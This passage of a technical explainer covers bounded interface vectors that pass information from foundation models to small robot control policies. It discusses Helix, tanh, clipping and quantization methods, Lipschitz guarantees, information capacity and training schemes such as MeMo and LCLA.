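# Bounded Vectors Between Foundation Models and Reinforcement-Learning Policies

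## A large model, a small policy and the vector between them

Some AI systems, most of them robots, are controlled by two neural networks, one much larger than the other. The larger one is a foundation model, a network pretrained on broad data (usually text and images from the internet), and it processes the instruction and the scene. The smaller one turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The large network sends the small one a list of numbers. Papers call this list a latent, an embedding or a context vector; a plainer name is the interface vector, written $z$. In some designs $z$ is bounded, meaning that every number in it must lie within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Designers hope that limiting what the large network can send will make the small one easier to check, test and reuse.

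### One robot and one cup

Suppose somebody tells a household robot to fetch a cup. The foundation model receives a camera image of the kitchen and the instruction, and it computes $z$, a vector of, say, 32 numbers. Training makes these numbers useful to the small network, but none of them has to be the cup's position. The small network receives $z$ along with the robot's joint angles and speeds, and often a camera image of its own. It outputs an action, such as a target angle for every joint. The motors move, the sensors return new readings, and the small network computes another action, usually from the same $z$, because the large model has not yet finished its next pass.

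A policy is a rule that takes what a robot senses and returns what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, split one policy into two steps. In simplified symbols, the large model first produces $z$ and the small policy then produces the action:

$$z \sim P_{\text{large}}(\,\cdot \mid x, \ell) \qquad\qquad A \sim P_{\text{small}}(\,\cdot \mid x, q, z)$$

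Here $x$ stands for the camera images, $\ell$ for the instruction, $q$ for the robot's readings of its own body and $A$ for a short run of future actions. The sign $\sim$ means that the network draws the item on the left from a probability distribution that depends on whatever follows the bar. The split was written for a $z$ that people can read, such as a written subtask, but it also describes a $z$ made of unlabelled numbers. The instruction $\ell$ appears only in the large model's step, so the words "fetch the cup" can affect the robot's movement only through $z$. The images appear in both steps, so a bound on $z$ limits what the large model can do to the small policy but not the effect of an odd camera image that reaches the small policy directly.

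Many small policies in this arrangement learn by imitation: they copy recorded demonstrations of the task. Others learn by reinforcement learning. An engineer writes a reward, a number that scores each moment of an attempt: something positive as the hand nears the cup, something very negative for a fall. The policy makes many attempts, mostly in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It collects a batch of the policy's own attempts and estimates for each action an advantage $D$, meaning how much better things went than expected. It then maximises the average of

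$$\min\big(rD,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,D\big)$$

where $r$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. For an action that went well, the objective stops rising once $r$ passes 1.2; for one that went badly, it stops rising once $r$ falls below 0.8. The policy thus has no incentive to change abruptly on the strength of one batch. This clipping restrains the policy's updates. It puts no limit on $z$, and a designer who uses PPO has not thereby bounded anything at the interface.

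### Where the numbers come from

A foundation model internally represents each word and image patch as an embedding, a list of numbers. Inputs the model treats alike have similar lists. The length of the list is its dimension, $d$. These embeddings are often too long for a small policy, or otherwise the wrong length, so designers add an adapter, a small trained network that converts them to a length the policy can use.

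In *OpenHelix*, for example, Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025) used LLaVA-7B as the large model. It handles text and images, and each of its embeddings holds 4,096 numbers. They kept its existing weights frozen during training, appended one new marker to the end of each instruction, and trained only that marker's embedding. They then took the model's final-layer output at the marker's position and passed it through a linear layer that reduced the 4,096 numbers to 512. This layer has about 2.1 million weights, roughly 0.03 per cent of LLaVA-7B's 7 billion. It shortens the vector but does not bound its values, because a linear layer only multiplies and adds, so bigger inputs give bigger outputs.

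Such systems belong to a wider class called vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which start from a model pretrained on images and text and learn to output robot actions. The term dates from RT-2, which wrote robot actions as text tokens. A VLA need not contain an interface vector. Kadam and Parsa classify RT-2 as monolithic, meaning that one network maps images to actions. They classify π0, a later VLA, the same way because its action-producing part, though it has its own weights, draws on the rest of the model at every layer. In what they call a dual system, a slow model passes latent features to a fast action module, so a limit can be placed at a single point. They use "hierarchical" for systems with a readable intermediate output, such as a sentence or a path drawn on the image.

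### Helix

The best-known dual system is Helix, which Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced in February 2025. Figure's *Helix* describes the large part, System 2, as an openly available vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a spoken-language command. It runs 7 to 9 times a second and produces one continuous vector each time. The small part, System 1, has 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It receives more recent images and body readings of the same kinds, and a projection turns System 2's vector into one more item in the sequence that System 1 processes. System 1 outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head, and an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which helps the robot stop.

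The number of actions that each vector governs follows from the two rates:

$$\frac{200}{9} \approx 22 \qquad\qquad \frac{200}{7} \approx 29$$

Between 22 and 29 consecutive actions share each vector, over 111 to 143 milliseconds. Helix controls 35 degrees of freedom, so each vector influences roughly 780 to 1,000 separate motor targets. If System 2 starts each pass as soon as it finishes the last, the image used to produce a vector is already one pass old when the vector arrives and two passes old, or 220 to 290 milliseconds, when the next vector replaces it. A cup can slide some way in that time, but System 1 has its own camera input to correct for this. Figure also trained the two systems with an artificial delay between their inputs, matched to the delay on the real robot.

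The most obvious reason for having two parts is the difference in speed. Cui and colleagues report that RT-2 ran at 1 to 3 Hz with 55 billion parameters and at about 5 Hz with 5 billion, while lightweight policies run at around 50 Hz. They also tested whether running the large model less often hurt performance. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm attempts five instructions in a row, they used each vector for 10 steps of the small policy, then for 60, which in this setup meant that the large model ran once. The average number of instructions completed barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.44. This supports dividing the work between the two models, but the likely explanation is that the vector held little information about the scene that could become outdated. In an earlier variant of the system, they found that the vector mostly encoded the wording of the instruction and varied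 little as the scene changed. A later training task, in which the vector was used to predict the robot's actions, improved performance, so the weakness may come from the training rather than the two-part design.

The surveys differ on whether the small policy must have its own view of the world. Cui and colleagues require it. By their account, the fast part of GR00T N1, a humanoid model, lacks live camera input, so they don't call the model a "dual system". Kadam and Parsa do. The disagreement matters for the interface because a small policy without a camera depends on $z$ for everything about the cup, and the 32 bounded numbers would then have to carry much more information.

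Helix, which appears often in discussions of this arrangement, is evidence that a single learned vector can connect a large model to a fast controller on a real robot. Figure doesn't describe any bound on the vector, so Helix is not evidence about bounded vectors. Figure doesn't give the vector's dimension either, and Cui and colleagues enter "N/A" for Helix's latent representation in a table comparing dual systems.

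*Introducing Helix 02*, which Figure published in January 2026, extends control to the whole body and adds a third network below the first two. System 2 now produces what Figure calls "semantic latents", again with no stated bound or dimension. System 1 turns these into joint targets at 200 Hz, and System 0, which has 10 million parameters, turns the targets into motor commands at 1,000 Hz. Figure trained System 0 by reinforcement learning in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. System 0 is the only part of Helix 02 that Figure describes as trained this way, and it receives joint targets from System 1 rather than a latent vector from the foundation model. Engineers can interpret these targets directly, and the robot's mechanics determine their sensible range.

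Helix 2.5 followed on 17 September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure trained it from random weights on recordings of human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model. According to the company, this pretraining raised the success rate on household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 per cent. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed the figures. Infobae does not describe a vector between the model's parts, and the result has no clear bearing on the interface.

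### Demonstrations and reinforcement

Helix's fast policy learned by imitating people rather than from reward, so it is not a reinforcement-learning policy. Figure collected about 500 hours of data from people operating robots remotely, then used another model to write an instruction matching each clip. Figure trained both networks together to reproduce the operators' actions, using a regression loss, which measures how far the network's action is from the operator's.

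The two kinds of policy differ less at the interface. Once training ends, each is a fixed function of its sensor readings and $z$. Whether the policy was trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, we can ask how large $z$ can get, which values of $z$ occurred in training, and what the function returns at the edge of the range. The training data do differ. In imitation, each $z$ accompanies a movement that a competent person made. In reinforcement learning, the policy encounters $z$ while making its own mistakes, in positions no operator would have got into. The designer can also draw $z$ at random from the whole permitted range during training, but only if such a range has been defined.

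### Bounded, low-dimensional, discrete, interpretable

People who favour a narrow interface tend to praise it in several ways at once, as if small, limited and readable came to the same thing. They are separate properties. A vector is bounded if there is some number $B$, fixed in advance, such that $|z_i| \le B$ for every coordinate $i$. It is low-dimensional if $d$ is small, with no agreed cut-off; 8 is low and 4,096 is not. It is discrete if it can take only separate values, like entries on a menu, with nothing in between. And it is interpretable if a person can tell what a given value, or a change in it, will make the robot do. Two vectors for the robot with the cup show how the properties come apart:

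- 4,096 learned numbers, each between −1 and 1: bounded, but not low-dimensional.
- Two numbers, the cup's distance ahead and to the left in metres, with no limit on either: low-dimensional and interpretable, but not bounded.

The small policy in the second case could receive a distance of a million metres, far from anything in its training, and nobody could predict what it would do. The bound in the first case rules out such a value but still leaves an enormous space. With 4,096 coordinates each between −1 and 1, the permitted region has $2^{4096}$ corners, a number with more than 1,200 digits, while the region for a two-number vector with the same limits has four. Testing the small policy across the whole permitted region requires both the bound and the low dimension, and even then training may have covered only a small part of that region.

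A discrete vector is bounded if it is chosen from a finite set, since one entry must be the largest, but it isn't necessarily interpretable. For example, a large model might choose among 1,024 learned codes, each 512 numbers long, that mean nothing to a person looking at them. Interpretability is the hardest of the four properties to obtain, because a designer can impose the others by construction. A designer can limit a coordinate to the range from −1 to 1 with one line of code, but has to run experiments to find out what the coordinate does, and these may not give a simple answer.

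### Why designers keep the interface narrow

The most common reason given for this design is speed. The small policy can run at hundreds of hertz because it reads a finished vector instead of waiting for the large model. Training also takes less compute, since the foundation model is frozen and only an adapter and a small network are trained. Bounding the vector can help keep it within the set of values that the small policy saw in training and can be expected to handle. A bound also makes formal proofs about the small policy conceivable, because such proofs need a definite set of inputs to cover. Finally, a stable interface should make it possible to use one controller with several large models, or one large model with several robots.

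These reasons require different properties. Speed requires a small second network, but the vector can be unbounded, as Helix suggests. Proof requires a bounded vector. Reuse requires the numbers to keep their meaning when one side changes, and neither a bound nor a low dimension ensures that. Figure lists among Helix's advantages that its engineers can work on each system separately, but it trained the two jointly, passing the error signal from System 1 back through the vector into System 2. Such training gives the vector whatever meaning suits that pair, so a new System 2 would have to learn the same meaning or be paired with a new System 1.

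### Two directions of traffic

In Helix and in the cup example, the large model passes information to the small policy, which moves the robot. The reverse arrangement also exists, in which a small policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs a vector that a frozen foundation model takes as an extra input, and the large model's output moves the robot. In the cup example, the large model would already be able to reach and grasp roughly, and the small policy would learn which vector makes it grasp this cup by the handle.

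The bound protects whichever network receives the vector. When the large model sends it, the bound shields the small network from inputs unlike those in its training. The small policy can also send the vector to the large model, which was not trained alongside it and may produce nonsense if the input is too far from its usual range. Reward alone will not prevent this, because optimizing for reward can push the policy toward extreme values. A limit on $z$ keeps the policy's search within a set that the designer has chosen.

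## How the vector is bounded and how much it can carry

To bound the vector, a designer adds a step after the adapter that maps the adapter's raw output $u$ to a vector $z$ inside a fixed region. During training, the error signal that adjusts the adapter travels back from the small policy through this step, and some ways of bounding weaken or block that signal.

### Squashing each number with tanh

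A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, applied to each coordinate separately:

$$z_i = \tanh(u_i) = \frac{e^{u_i} - e^{-u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{-u_i}}$$

When $u_i$ is close to 0, tanh returns almost the same value. For large positive or negative $u_i$, it levels off just short of 1 or −1, so $z$ always lies in the box $[-1,1]^d$. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) uses tanh this way in FEARL, a framework that joins a large controller to a small safety network. The paper's proof method requires the bound. FEARL's vectors have between 12 and 128 numbers depending on the task, and 16 in the version built on SmolVLA, a compact VLA.

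The weakness of tanh is its gradient, $1-\tanh^2(u)$, which multiplies the error signal as it passes back through the function. The gradient is 1 at $u=0$, 0.42 at $u=1$ and about 0.01 at $u=3$. A coordinate where $u$ has drifted to 3 receives about a hundredth of the correction it would get at 0, so it almost stops learning. Engineers call such a coordinate saturated. It carries no information if its output stays near 1 for every input, and it takes effectively only two values if its output is near 1 for some inputs and near −1 for the others.

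Most of the evidence on saturation concerns robot actions, which designers often squash with tanh too. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that squashes its actions this way. It found that 46.4 per cent of the raw values the policy sampled were beyond about 2.2 in either direction, where the gradient is below 0.05. Saturation doesn't always hurt performance. *VRL3* (2022), a framework for learning control from images, reports large raw values on simulated hand tasks with little apparent effect. It still adds a penalty for raw values beyond 5. The penalty acts on $u$ directly, so the flatness of tanh doesn't weaken it, but it starts only at 5, where the gradient of tanh has already fallen to 0.0002.

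Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, tried to restore the lost signal on a task that ought to favour doing so, in which a simulated cart must come to rest at a target as fast as possible. The best control is full thrust one way, then full thrust the other. Each step subtracts one point, and the best possible average was −30.3. Ordinary SAC scored −31.6 over ten training runs. When Shamass added a copy of the error signal that skipped the tanh factor, the policy spent 99 per cent of its steps at or near full thrust and scored −195.5, because it no longer switched direction properly. Adding the copy only for actions between 0.9 and 0.999 of full thrust gave a score of −108.6.

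Shamass's explanation is that a small factor slows a coordinate without changing where it should settle, while the extra signal keeps pushing it outwards indefinitely. This is a decent argument against tampering with the gradient, but weaker evidence that a saturated interface is harmless, because the cart's best action is at the limit and SAC also rewards randomness, which pulls raw values back from the flat region. An adapter that learns only from the small policy's errors has no such pull unless the designer adds one.

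### Clipping

Clipping leaves a number alone inside the range and cuts it off at the edge:

$$z_i = \max(-1, \min(1, u_i))$$

Clipping has a gradient of 1 inside the range and 0 outside it, so a coordinate outside the range receives no correction through $z$. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this problem in a policy that takes a long random vector as an extra input. Without tanh, many of the policy's actions were clipped at the limits, which blocked exploration and gradients and often made training fail.

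*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) combines the two steps, clipping the raw value before applying tanh. The clip keeps exploration noise effective, because tanh is nearly flat at large raw values and noise there hardly changes the action. For example, $\tanh(3)$ and $\tanh(5)$ differ by only about 0.005. The combination did slightly better than clipping alone.

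Clipping makes more sense as a safeguard on a finished system. If the vectors almost never leave the range, clipping doesn't affect ordinary use, but it still prevents extreme values, such as a coordinate of a million.

### Scaling to a sphere

Instead of limiting each number, a designer can fix the length of the whole vector:

$$z = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

Every $z$ then lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. This is about the length of a random vector whose $d$ coordinates are each drawn from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because the square of each coordinate averages 1 and the squared length therefore averages $d$. The length varies by only about 0.7, however large $d$ is. With $d=256$, the radius is 16, and nearly every such vector has a length within 2 of that. A designer can therefore draw a normal vector and rescale it slightly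 to get a uniform sample from the sphere, which is useful for training. BFM-Zero, a humanoid controller, uses a sphere for its vectors.

The sphere bounds individual coordinates only loosely, since one can reach 16 if the others are zero. A small movement of $u$ perpendicular to itself moves $z$ by $\sqrt{d}/\lVert u\rVert$ times as much, so $z$ barely responds when $u$ is very long, which is a form of saturation. When $u$ is close to zero, a tiny change can swing $z$ to the other side of the sphere.

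Fixing the length of $u$ also means that only its direction can carry information. In *PoLAR*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that describe the change between two video frames, so that the length reflects how much changes and the direction reflects what kind of change it is. A robot model that predicted both did better on a simulated benchmark than one that predicted the direction alone. But they removed the length after training had put information in it. In comparable systems without this training, the length hardly varied with the time between frames, so fixing it would probably have done little harm. A system trained with fixed-length vectors from the start could also learn to represent small and large changes as different directions.

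### Penalising large values

A fourth method adds a cost to the training objective instead of a step to the network. The adapter outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each coordinate and draws $z_i$ from the normal distribution they define. Training then charges for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from the standard normal:

$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

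The weight $\beta$ scales the penalty on large values. With $\sigma_i = 1$, a mean of 3 adds a penalty of $4.5\beta$ and a mean of 10 adds $50\beta$. Training will still produce a mean of 10 if that improves the rest of the objective by more than $50\beta$. This matters most when a small policy chooses the vector to maximise reward.

A normal distribution is unbounded, so large values occur even when the KL penalty makes the vector's numbers match one exactly. A standard normal number falls outside ±3 about 0.27 per cent of the time. About 4 per cent of vectors with 16 such numbers contain at least one outside that range, so a robot that receives eight vectors a second would receive such a vector about every three seconds. A KL penalty alone therefore does not strictly bound the vector, and anyone who needs a guarantee has to combine it with one of the other methods.

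### Rounding to a few levels

Finite scalar quantization first bounds each coordinate and then rounds it to one of $L$ levels. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, give this form, for an odd number of levels:

$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh(u_i)\big)$$

With $L=5$, the levels are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and dividing by 2 brings them back into the range from −1 to 1. A vector of $d$ coordinates can then take $L^d$ different values. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the adapter from learning. The usual fix, the straight-through estimator, replaces that zero with 1 in the backward pass, so gradients pass through the rounding step unchanged.

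Mentzer and colleagues proposed the rounding method as a replacement for vector quantization, in which the network learns a menu of whole vectors and picks the nearest. With vector quantization, many entries in a large menu tend to go unused. In an image-generation test with a menu of about 1,000 codes, rounding used all of them and vector quantization used 81 per cent, with almost identical image quality. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Impact of Data and Model Scaling on High-Level Control*, found a similar gap for the movements of a humanoid robot. Their version of rounding replaced tanh with a sigmoid, which squashes values to the range from 0 to 1. It kept more than 99 per cent of codes in use, while vector quantization fell below 90 per cent as the menu grew. A menu of 65,536 codes generally gave better movements than one of 256, except when the model choosing the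 codes was small. A decoder turns their codes into a full-body motion for a separate controller to follow, so the controller never receives the codes. SONIC, another humanoid controller, takes quantized tokens as input.

The table follows one coordinate through the three methods that treat coordinates separately.

| Raw value $u$ | tanh | Gradient of tanh | Clipping | Gradient of clipping | Five levels |
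|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.961 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With five levels, the output reaches 1 once $u$ passes 0.97, where the gradient of tanh is still 0.44. The adapter can therefore send an extreme value without entering the flat region, though nothing stops it from drifting there. But rounding makes the output coarse. All raw values between −0.25 and 0.25 become 0, and a tiny change that crosses the threshold moves the coordinate by half a unit.

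### What a bound guarantees about the action

A bound limits how far apart two vectors can be. To turn that into a limit on the robot's behaviour, we also need to know how sensitive the small policy is to $z$. Suppose that for any fixed sensor readings $q$, moving $z$ by some distance changes the action by at most $K$ times that distance:

$$\lVert \pi(q,z) - \pi(q,z') \rVert \le K \lVert z - z' \rVert$$

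$K$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to $z$. The two points of the box $[-1,1]^d$ that lie furthest apart are opposite corners. They differ by 2 in every coordinate, so by Pythagoras the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{\underbrace{2^2 + \dots + 2^2}_{d}} = 2\sqrt{d}$$

Replacing one permitted vector with another can therefore change the action by at most $2K\sqrt{d}$. The sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ passes through the corners of the box and has the same diameter, so it gives the same guarantee. An unbounded vector gives no such guarantee, however small $K$ is, unless the action itself is bounded.

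For $d=16$ the limit is $8K$. If the action is a target angle for one joint and $K$ is 0.01 radians per unit, the large model can shift the target by at most 0.08 radians, or about 5 degrees, even if it has completely misread the scene. If $K$ is 10, the limit is 80 radians, or nearly 13 full turns, which adds no protection for a joint that can only swing through 3 radians.

If the policy's output is a single number between −1 and 1, two outputs can never differ by more than 2, so the guarantee is useful only when $8K < 2$, or $K < 1/4$. With $K$ that small, moving one coordinate across its whole range changes the output by less than 0.5, so the large model has to move many coordinates together to change the output much. Making $K$ small enough to protect the policy from a bad vector therefore also limits what a good vector can do.

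Trained networks don't usually have a small $K$ unless the designer imposes one. A simple upper bound on $K$ is the product of the weight matrices' largest stretch factors. FEARL's small network has two hidden layers of 32 units, so it has three weight matrices. If each could stretch its input by up to a factor of 5, the upper bound on $K$ would be 125 and the limit on the action would be 1,000. The true $K$ may be far lower, but it is much harder to find.

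Shrinking the box doesn't help by itself. If we divide every coordinate by 10 and multiply the small policy's first-layer weights for $z$ by 10, the robot behaves exactly as before. The box has a tenth of the diameter, but $K$ is ten times as large, so their product is unchanged.

### How many bits fit through

A bound on the values of $z$ hardly limits the information in it. A computer usually stores each coordinate as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has about $2^{32}$ possible values. Roughly half of them lie between −1 and 1, because this format packs its values densely around zero. Each bounded coordinate can therefore still take about $2^{31}$ values and carry 31 bits. For 16 coordinates that makes

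$$16 \times 31 = 496 \text{ bits}$$

against 512 without the bound. Confining the vector to the box has removed one bit per coordinate, or 3 per cent. At eight bits per character, 496 bits hold 62 characters of plain text, which is room enough for "fetch the blue cup from the shelf to the left of the sink".

This is an upper limit, and no ordinary small policy could use that much information. Half of those $2^{31}$ values are closer to zero than about $10^{-19}$, and a network won't distinguish between them. If the policy can tell coordinates apart only in steps of 0.001, each has 2,001 distinguishable values and the vector carries about 175 bits. That lower limit comes from the policy's resolution, not from the bound, and a different small policy, or the same one after more training, might distinguish finer steps.

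Rounding does limit the information. *Robust Residual Finite Scalar Quantization for Neural Compression* (2025) gives the general formula, $\sum_i \log_2 L_i$ bits for a vector whose coordinates have $L_i$ levels. Sixteen coordinates with 5 levels each, a setting that Mentzer had used earlier for compressing images, carry

$$16 \times \log_2 5 \approx 37 \text{ bits}$$

That is about 150 billion different vectors. A computer testing a million a second would need 42 hours to get through them all for a single set of sensor readings.

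Noise works too. Suppose the system adds a random number with standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate before the small policy receives it. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives the most that can get through, given the average square of the signal, $P$, and of the noise, $N$. A coordinate in $[-1,1]$ has $P \le 1$, and here $N = 0.1^2 = 0.01$, so

$$16 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{0.01}\right) \approx 53 \text{ bits}$$

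The formula overestimates the maximum somewhat because it allows occasional values beyond ±1 as long as the average stays low, while the vector's bounds allow none. Coordinates spread evenly over the range would carry at least 37 bits, so the true maximum is between 37 and 53 bits.

The bound matters here because without one the adapter could make the noise negligible by sending larger values. Coordinates ten times as large would raise the ceiling from 53 bits to 106. The ceiling also depends on the noise being present, so noise that a designer adds only during training places no ceiling on the finished system.

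At 8 vectors a second, roughly Helix's rate, the figures for 16 coordinates come to:

| Limit on the vector | Bits per vector | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, no bound | 512 | 4,096 |
| 32-bit numbers in $[-1,1]$ | 496 | 3,968 |
| 16-bit numbers in $[-1,1]$ | 240 | 1,920 |
| $[-1,1]$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1 | at most 53 | at most 426 |
| Five levels per coordinate | 37 | 297 |

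A KL penalty restrains how much information the vector $z$ carries about the input without bounding its values, the reverse of what the box does. The average KL divergence, before weighting by $\beta$, is always at least as large as that information. If the average is 35 nats, the vector carries at most about 50 bits on average.

PoLAR's discrete version uses one token for length and four for direction, each with 16 options, for a total of 20 bits. Jeong and colleagues report that this version succeeds 62.3 per cent of the time on four simulated tasks, against 56.6 per cent for π0.5, a VLA with broader pretraining. This doesn't show that 20 bits are enough, because the network that produces the actions also receives the large model's internal activations for the image and the tokens, which can carry far more than 20 bits.

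### Keeping what predicts the action

A count of bits treats all information alike. For the robot fetching a cup, ten bits about the cup's position are worth more than a hundred about the kitchen tiles. The information bottleneck is an objective that makes this distinction. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, a study from September 2026, write it as

$$\max_{\phi}\; I(Z;A) - \alpha\, I(Z;X \mid A)$$

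$X$ is the input (images and instruction), $A$ is the action an expert would take, and $Z=\phi(X)$ is what passes across the interface. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity narrows down another. The first term rewards information about the action. The second penalises whatever $Z$ still contains about the input once the action is known, such as the colour of the tiles, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. The rationale for the penalty is that irrelevant detail makes it harder for the small policy to generalise. The objective does not require $Z$ to be bounded or short.

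Liu and colleagues used this objective to choose which layer's activations to pass from a foundation model to the action network, rather than to train an interface. A foundation model processes its input in dozens of layers, and any of them could supply the activations. For three frozen models and two simulated benchmarks, they trained a separate action network on every layer and repeated each training run three times.

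To judge a layer with less computation, they estimated how much it reveals about the action using a method called InfoNCE. A small scoring network receives one action and the activations from 512 moments, and must pick the moment the action came from. The better it does on data it hasn't trained on, the higher the layer's score. In theory the score is a lower limit on $I(Z;A)$, and it can't exceed $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits.

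| Model and benchmark | Layers | Best layer | Success at best layer | Success at deepest layer | Loss from using InfoNCE's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, LIBERO | 28 | 15 | 76.3% | 62.9% | 2.1 points |
| Qwen, LIBERO | 28 | 3 | 76.8% | 55.6% | 7.3 points |
| ABot, LIBERO | 36 | 31 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 1.8 points |
| Cosmos, CALVIN | 28 | 11 | 64.4% | 39.6% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen, CALVIN | 28 | 16 | 64.7% | 36.0% | 2.2 points |
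| ABot, CALVIN | 36 | 12 | 66.1% | 48.8% | 8.8 points |

The deepest layer was never the best. Choosing it lowered success by 17.89 points on average compared with the best layer, while choosing the layer with the highest InfoNCE score lowered it by 3.71. Selecting a layer by InfoNCE score took between a thirty-third and a ninth of the computing time needed to test every layer. Using layer 16 everywhere would have lowered success by 3.28 points, but identifying layer 16 as a good choice required the full set of tests. Of 54 combinations of layers, 47 did worse than the best single layer.

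These results do not fit well with a literal reading of the theory. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so a later layer can't contain more information about the action than an earlier one. If total information determined performance, the first layer would always be the best, and InfoNCE scores would fall steadily with depth. Instead, the scores rose and fell roughly in line with the success rate. Liu and colleagues show that InfoNCE and action prediction have the same bottleneck objective with different weights, and they suggest that irrelevant information hampers both kinds of training, though they leave room for other explanations. A simple one is that the score measures what a small network can extract, which is also what limits the network that produces the actions.

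That would matter for bounded vectors, because a limit on the number of bits doesn't determine how easily the small policy can use them. The study doesn't test this directly. Its interface is a long sequence of activations, each with 2,048 or 2,560 numbers and no stated bound, and all its tests were in simulation.

### Using noise to narrow a boundary

In *MeMo*, Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce how much information a vector carries across a boundary without shortening the vector. Neither side of their boundary is a foundation model. A "boss" network observes a whole simulated robot and sends a vector to each of several modules, small networks that each control one leg or body segment and observe only its joints. They wanted modules that other robots could reuse. A module is worth reusing only if it does a fair share of the control itself, which it won't if the boss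 dictates what every joint does.

They illustrate this with an arm whose five motors together turn a lever. Ideally the boss would send one number, the lever's angle, and the module would work out the five motor commands. But training with a one-number interface proved difficult to optimise. They kept a longer vector and added Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation 1 to it while the modules learned to imitate an expert controller $F$:

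$$\min_{B,W}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\big(W(B(s)+\eta) - F(s)\big)^2\right]$$

$B$ is the boss, $W$ the module and $s$ the state of the robot. Expanding the square gives the ordinary imitation error, plus a term that measures how much the noise changes the module's output, plus a cross term that nearly vanishes because the noise has zero mean. Minimizing the second term trains the module not to respond to most directions in which the vector can vary, so the boss has to encode what matters in the few directions to which the module still responds.

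The measurements are consistent with this account. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues calculated how strongly a module's output responds to changes of the vector in different directions. When they trained with noise, a few directions had a strong effect and the rest had very little, whereas without noise most directions had effects of similar size. In terms of the Lipschitz calculation, the noise made the policy insensitive to most of the box while leaving it sensitive where the boss needed it. Penalizing the module's sensitivity directly gave worse results, perhaps because the penalty also discourages sensitivity in the useful directions.

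The modules also transferred well. The researchers moved leg and body modules from a six-legged robot to one with twelve legs and trained a new boss by reinforcement learning. The new boss needed about half as much experience as the best alternative and ended with better performance. A transfer from six to ten legs on a robot with mixed body parts gave the same result. On a worm-like robot, the method learned faster but ended with the same performance as one of the alternatives. In a separate test on the original six-legged robot, the researchers froze the modules and retrained only the boss. With modules trained with noise, the boss reached the best alternative's final score in under half the time. The alternatives included modules trained without noise and modules trained with penalties on large signals.

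MeMo doesn't establish how many bits crossed the boundary. In the walking experiments, each module received 128 numbers from the boss. The boss uses tanh layers, which may have kept these numbers between −1 and 1, but Tjandrasuwita and colleagues state no bound. If the numbers did stay in that range, noise of standard deviation 1 limited each to at most half a bit during training, or 64 bits per module. Otherwise, the boss could have reduced the noise's effect by sending larger values. Adding noise made modules faster to reuse when they were trained by imitation, but the same kind of noise didn't help when they were trained by reinforcement learning, even with a technique designed to keep such training stable.

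## How the two parts are trained to share a vector

Anyone who joins a foundation model to a small policy has to decide how the vector between them gets its meaning. The policy can be trained first, and the foundation model then learns to produce vectors to which the policy already responds. Similarly, when Tjandrasuwita and colleagues froze MeMo's leg modules and moved them to another robot, a new boss controller had to learn which vectors made those modules walk. The designer can instead choose a set of vectors and what each one means, then train the policy to act on them. Or both parts can be trained together, so that the meaning emerges from their training.

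### Training the small policy first

In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) first used PPO to train a policy that drives a two-wheeled robot to a target object. The policy receives no images, only 159 numbers from a simulator for the goal's position, the robot's own motion and the positions of 50 clusters of obstacles. It has three hidden layers, with 512, 256 and 128 units, and outputs two wheel speeds. It succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. They then froze the policy and used the 256 activations of its middle layer as the interface vector $z$.

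A real robot can't get obstacle positions from a simulator, so it needs another way to obtain $z$. The researchers ran the frozen policy in a simulated room and recorded 52,000 moments, each with a camera image, an instruction such as "Navigate to the chair" and the policy's own $z$. They added four distorted copies of each image, giving about 260,000 examples. SigLIP2, a frozen vision-language model, converted the images and instructions to embeddings, and an adapter learned to compute an estimate $\hat z$ of the policy's vector from them. The adapter has 13 million weights, compared with 0.49 million in the policy.

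The adapter's loss has three terms:

$$0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} \;+\; 0.2\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2 \;+\; \lVert h(\hat z) - h(z) \rVert^2$$

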